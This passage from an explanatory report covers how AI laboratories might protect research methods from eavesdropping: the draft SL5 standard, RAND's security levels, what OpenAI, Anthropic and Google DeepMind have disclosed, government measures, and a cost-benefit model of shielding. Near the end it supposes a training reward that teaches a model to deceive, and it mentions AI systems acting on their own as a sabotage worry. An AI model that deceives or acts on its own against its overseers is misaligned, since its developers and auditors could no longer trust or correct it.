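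AI tools can also spread information between compartments. A coding assistant with access to the company's whole codebase may suggest one team's method to a researcher on another. The researcher may then display it on an unprotected screen or discuss it in an ordinary meeting room, without knowing it was secret.

### The SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe what protection would probably take, whereas *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which wants American laboratories to be able to withstand the strongest states' top-priority operations by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026 and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

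The draft puts the research network in "Red Zones" with no connection to outside networks. Red Zones need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding and filtered power, and all equipment in them must be wired. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and have radio and optical shielding. Computers that handle the weights of the most sensitive models also need racks shielded to the NSA 94-106 standard.

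Thiergart and colleagues say that a remote office on the protected network could be in a city, such as San Francisco, if it meets every requirement. They therefore don't share Gladstone's view that the research has to move somewhere isolated.

Following the staffing rules may cost more than building the walls. Only people who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Since the whole research network is inside these zones, every researcher who uses it would need either that level of vetting or a constant escort.

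The draft's speech requirements are weaker than its aim suggests. It requires Sound Group 3 or 4, the SCIF categories that correspond to STC 45 and STC 50. These categories aren't meant to stop a listener with instruments, so a laboratory following the draft would also need masking noise or an interior room.

It would also have trouble proving that it complied with the rules on radio emissions. The draft relies on TEMPEST/1-92, an American test standard whose emission limits are secret. The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility, although commercial pressure gives a company a reason to approve its own building.

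It is undecided how much of this applies to methods. Thiergart and colleagues write that the relevant SCIF rules depend on whether a laboratory is mainly protecting weights and encryption keys or is also worried about sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and theft of algorithms. They don't list which rules apply in each case, though that list would be the most useful part for a research office whose main secrets are conversations.

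The draft is written for a laboratory close to automating AI research. If models design and run most experiments, many methods will exist as text on an isolated network before any person mentions them. That would leave fewer conversations to overhear, but people would still read the results on screens and talk about which ones to pursue.

The acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer. Thiergart and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply endorsement, and it also doesn't show that either company has adopted the standard. According to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart mentors, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's official page at the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice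 falls short of SL5 and that laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### What laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's reported measures are the closest to what RAND recommends for conversations. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted projects to small groups of staff, which it called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing the model with them in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no network connection and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms.

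These measures limit who can enter a room or take part in a conversation. They protect against someone listening from outside the room only by reducing the number of places where people discuss the secret. Sound can still pass through a door with a fingerprint lock, and an offline computer's screen still radiates.

Anthropic is the clearest public case of a laboratory looking for eavesdroppers. It confirmed to CNBC in March 2025 that it has its offices swept for surveillance devices. A sweep would miss a listener outside the building. Anthropic has not publicly disclosed how often the sweeps take place or whether they have found anything.

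AI companies' formal security commitments mostly cover theft of model weights rather than leaks from conversations and electronics. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 companies and identifies protection of model weights as the security element. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, applied a security standard to its most capable models that was meant to stop criminals and corporate spies from stealing weights, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends stronger security as models become more dangerous, using RAND's levels for protecting weights as the scale. Both companies may have changed their policies since.

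| Developer | Publicly reported | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Project "tents"; offline systems; fingerprint checks for some rooms | Soundproofing, shielding, bug sweeps |
| Anthropic | Bug sweeps; a security standard for weights | Soundproofing, shielding, results of sweeps |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels for weights | Any measure against eavesdropping on research |

The gaps in the last column are only weak evidence that the measures don't exist, because a company has good reason not to tell spies which rooms it has shielded. But a company could let an outside specialist test its rooms, then publish the level of protection they reached without identifying the rooms. No frontier developer appears to have done this.

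### What governments require

A training method that a private company invents is not normally classified, so the American rules for SCIFs do not require the company to protect conversations about it from eavesdropping.

The newest federal measure is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems among the accord's terms. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. They face no penalty for missing the deadline.

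Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it is not known whether they will cover physical security. A separate plan for technical controls, due by the end of 2026, will cover areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*, 2026). News reports on the December agreement don't mention eavesdropping, secure rooms or the theft of methods. The agreement is mainly about what models might do, so the standards could omit building security and still be consistent with it.

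Laws also focus on protecting models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, which seems to mean data centres more than meeting rooms. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence use.

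Private companies may be unable to reach the highest security levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to require help from the national security agencies, for example with vetting staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Government help would be especially useful for emissions security, because the government holds the secret test limits and knows which attacks its own agencies have used.

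### Why the experts disagree about physical measures

Physical protection was one of the main subjects of disagreement in RAND's study. Participants from the intelligence agencies mostly considered soundproofing, shielding and similar measures essential against state attackers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money. RAND doesn't give numbers for either group.

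Differences in experience probably explain much of the disagreement between intelligence veterans and cybersecurity specialists. Intelligence veterans may know of successful operations that they can't describe. They also come from agencies where taxpayers fund the secure rooms and staff have always worked in them. Cybersecurity specialists learn from investigating break-ins, which leave records on computers, while eavesdropping with an antenna next door leaves none. Intelligence veterans may therefore overestimate how often commercial offices face this kind of eavesdropping, and cybersecurity specialists may underestimate it.

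The experts who wanted the strictest measures and those who stressed the costs generally agreed that these measures would be very costly and that they were needed to stop a state. They disagreed about whether an AI company's methods are worth that much trouble.

### A worked comparison of cost and loss

A protective measure pays for itself if the loss it is expected to prevent in a year is greater than its yearly cost, *C*. This happens when

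*p* > *C* / (*rL*),

where *L* is the loss from one successful theft and *r* is the share of thefts the measure prevents. The remaining term, *p*, is the chance in a given year that an eavesdropper takes a valuable method that would not have leaked some other way.

Suppose a new method saves a laboratory 12% of its $10 billion yearly computing bill, or $100 million a month, and that losing exclusive use would cost it the same amount each month. Each month there is a 20% chance that a competitor discovers the method independently or someone publishes it. The advantage therefore lasts five months on average, so *L* is about $500 million.

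Every figure in the table is an assumption. The second row covers a group of 50 researchers, and most of its cost is lost research time. In the third row, moving everyone slows research worth $5 billion a year by a tenth, and the site adds $100 million. In the last column, the theft costs the country as a whole $2 billion, four times what it costs the company.

| Added protection | Extra cost a year | Extra thefts prevented | Worthwhile for the company if *p* exceeds | Worthwhile for the country if *p* exceeds |
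|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinds, an interior meeting room, no phones, regular sweeps | $1 million | 40% | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Soundproof, shielded rooms for the group | $24 million | 40% | 12% | 3% |
| Guarded remote site for the whole laboratory | $600 million | 15% | Never | Never |

The cheap measures are worthwhile even if eavesdropping is very unlikely. If the annual chance is 1%, blinds and a ban on phones in sensitive meetings are worth their cost, but shielded rooms would cost a company far more than they save. Preventing eavesdropping can't by itself justify the cost of a remote site, though the site might still make sense if it also prevented thefts by intruders and insiders, which this calculation leaves out.

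The loss is smaller if a thief takes time to use a stolen method. If a competitor needs three months to build the method into a training run, there is only a 51% chance that it will still be exclusive by then. This roughly halves the expected loss, so the percentages in the first two rows double. Protecting a method with one month of exclusive use left is worth a fifth as much as protecting one with five months left.

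The calculation also helps to reconcile the experts who would deal with human leaks first with those who want shielding. Suppose an eavesdropper would succeed in 10% of years, but in four cases out of five a bribed employee would have supplied the same method anyway. Then *p* is only 2%. If the laboratory stops the bribery, *p* rises towards 10%, and shielded rooms become up to five times as valuable. It therefore makes sense to deal with human leaks first, but stopping them strengthens the case for shielding.

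### Who bears the loss

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that companies will protect their methods too little, because each pays the full cost of its own security while others share the loss from a theft. In the table, if *p* is between 3% and 12%, the country would gain from shielded rooms that the company has no financial reason to build.

A method is harder to keep secret when several laboratories know it. Suppose three companies know a method and a foreign state has a 10% chance of overhearing it at each. The state then has a 27% chance of getting it from at least one of them. If one company halves its own risk, that chance falls only to 23%, but if all three do, it falls to 14%. A company that pays for better rooms while its competitors don't slows its research and gets little extra protection, which is a good argument for a common standard.

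But the same example weakens the case for strict secrecy. If three companies have found a method independently, a fourth will probably find it soon, even without eavesdropping. Protection is most valuable for ideas that are hard to rediscover, and a company often can't tell which ideas those are until a competitor publishes.

The argument also assumes that the spread of a method harms everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on that, noting that techniques for medical reasoning and techniques that make weapons easier to build have very different consequences, and that people dispute whether spreading general improvements helps or harms society. If cheaper, better models benefit the public, a theft may harm the country less than it harms the company. In that case, the company has reason to spend too much on secrecy rather than too little.

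Strict security can also drive away the people who produce the methods. At ISL4, RAND's measures include monitoring staff communications and requiring staff to report personal relationships and get approval for travel. At ISL5, staff may have to live on site, and access is limited to people cleared by one country. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that in 2022 American institutions had about as many top AI researchers from China as from the United States. A laboratory with a rule admitting only cleared Americans could therefore lose much of its talent, and some of those people might join the competitors that the rule was meant to keep out.

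### What secrecy costs outsiders

Much of the field's progress came from methods that laboratories published. DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance model size and training text saved other developers from wasting computing power. RAND imagines a rival stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication and gaining an advantage that grew with each new model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published that work in 2017, so every developer could use it to make models more helpful and easier to control. If they had kept it in a secure room, other companies' models might have stayed harder to control for longer.

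Publication review, which RAND introduces at ISL4, doesn't have to stop this. A company could release safety methods and withhold those that only save computing. But many methods do both, and a reviewer whose job is to prevent leaks has little reason to risk approving a doubtful case.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Staff under constant monitoring may be afraid to report a danger, so RAND recommends whistleblower protections at ISL2 and above. Auditors may need to know how several teams built a model to judge whether it is safe, but ISL5 prevents staff in the most sensitive compartments from knowing that much. An auditor with access to everything would also be as attractive a target as the research director.

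Secure rooms could ease this conflict by letting companies show auditors material that they would never send outside, which is partly why Volkov and colleagues propose SCIFs for auditors. The auditors could then publish what they learned about a model's behaviour without revealing how it was trained. This works less well when the training method causes the behaviour. If the way a company rewards a model during training teaches it to deceive, other developers need to know enough about the method to avoid it.
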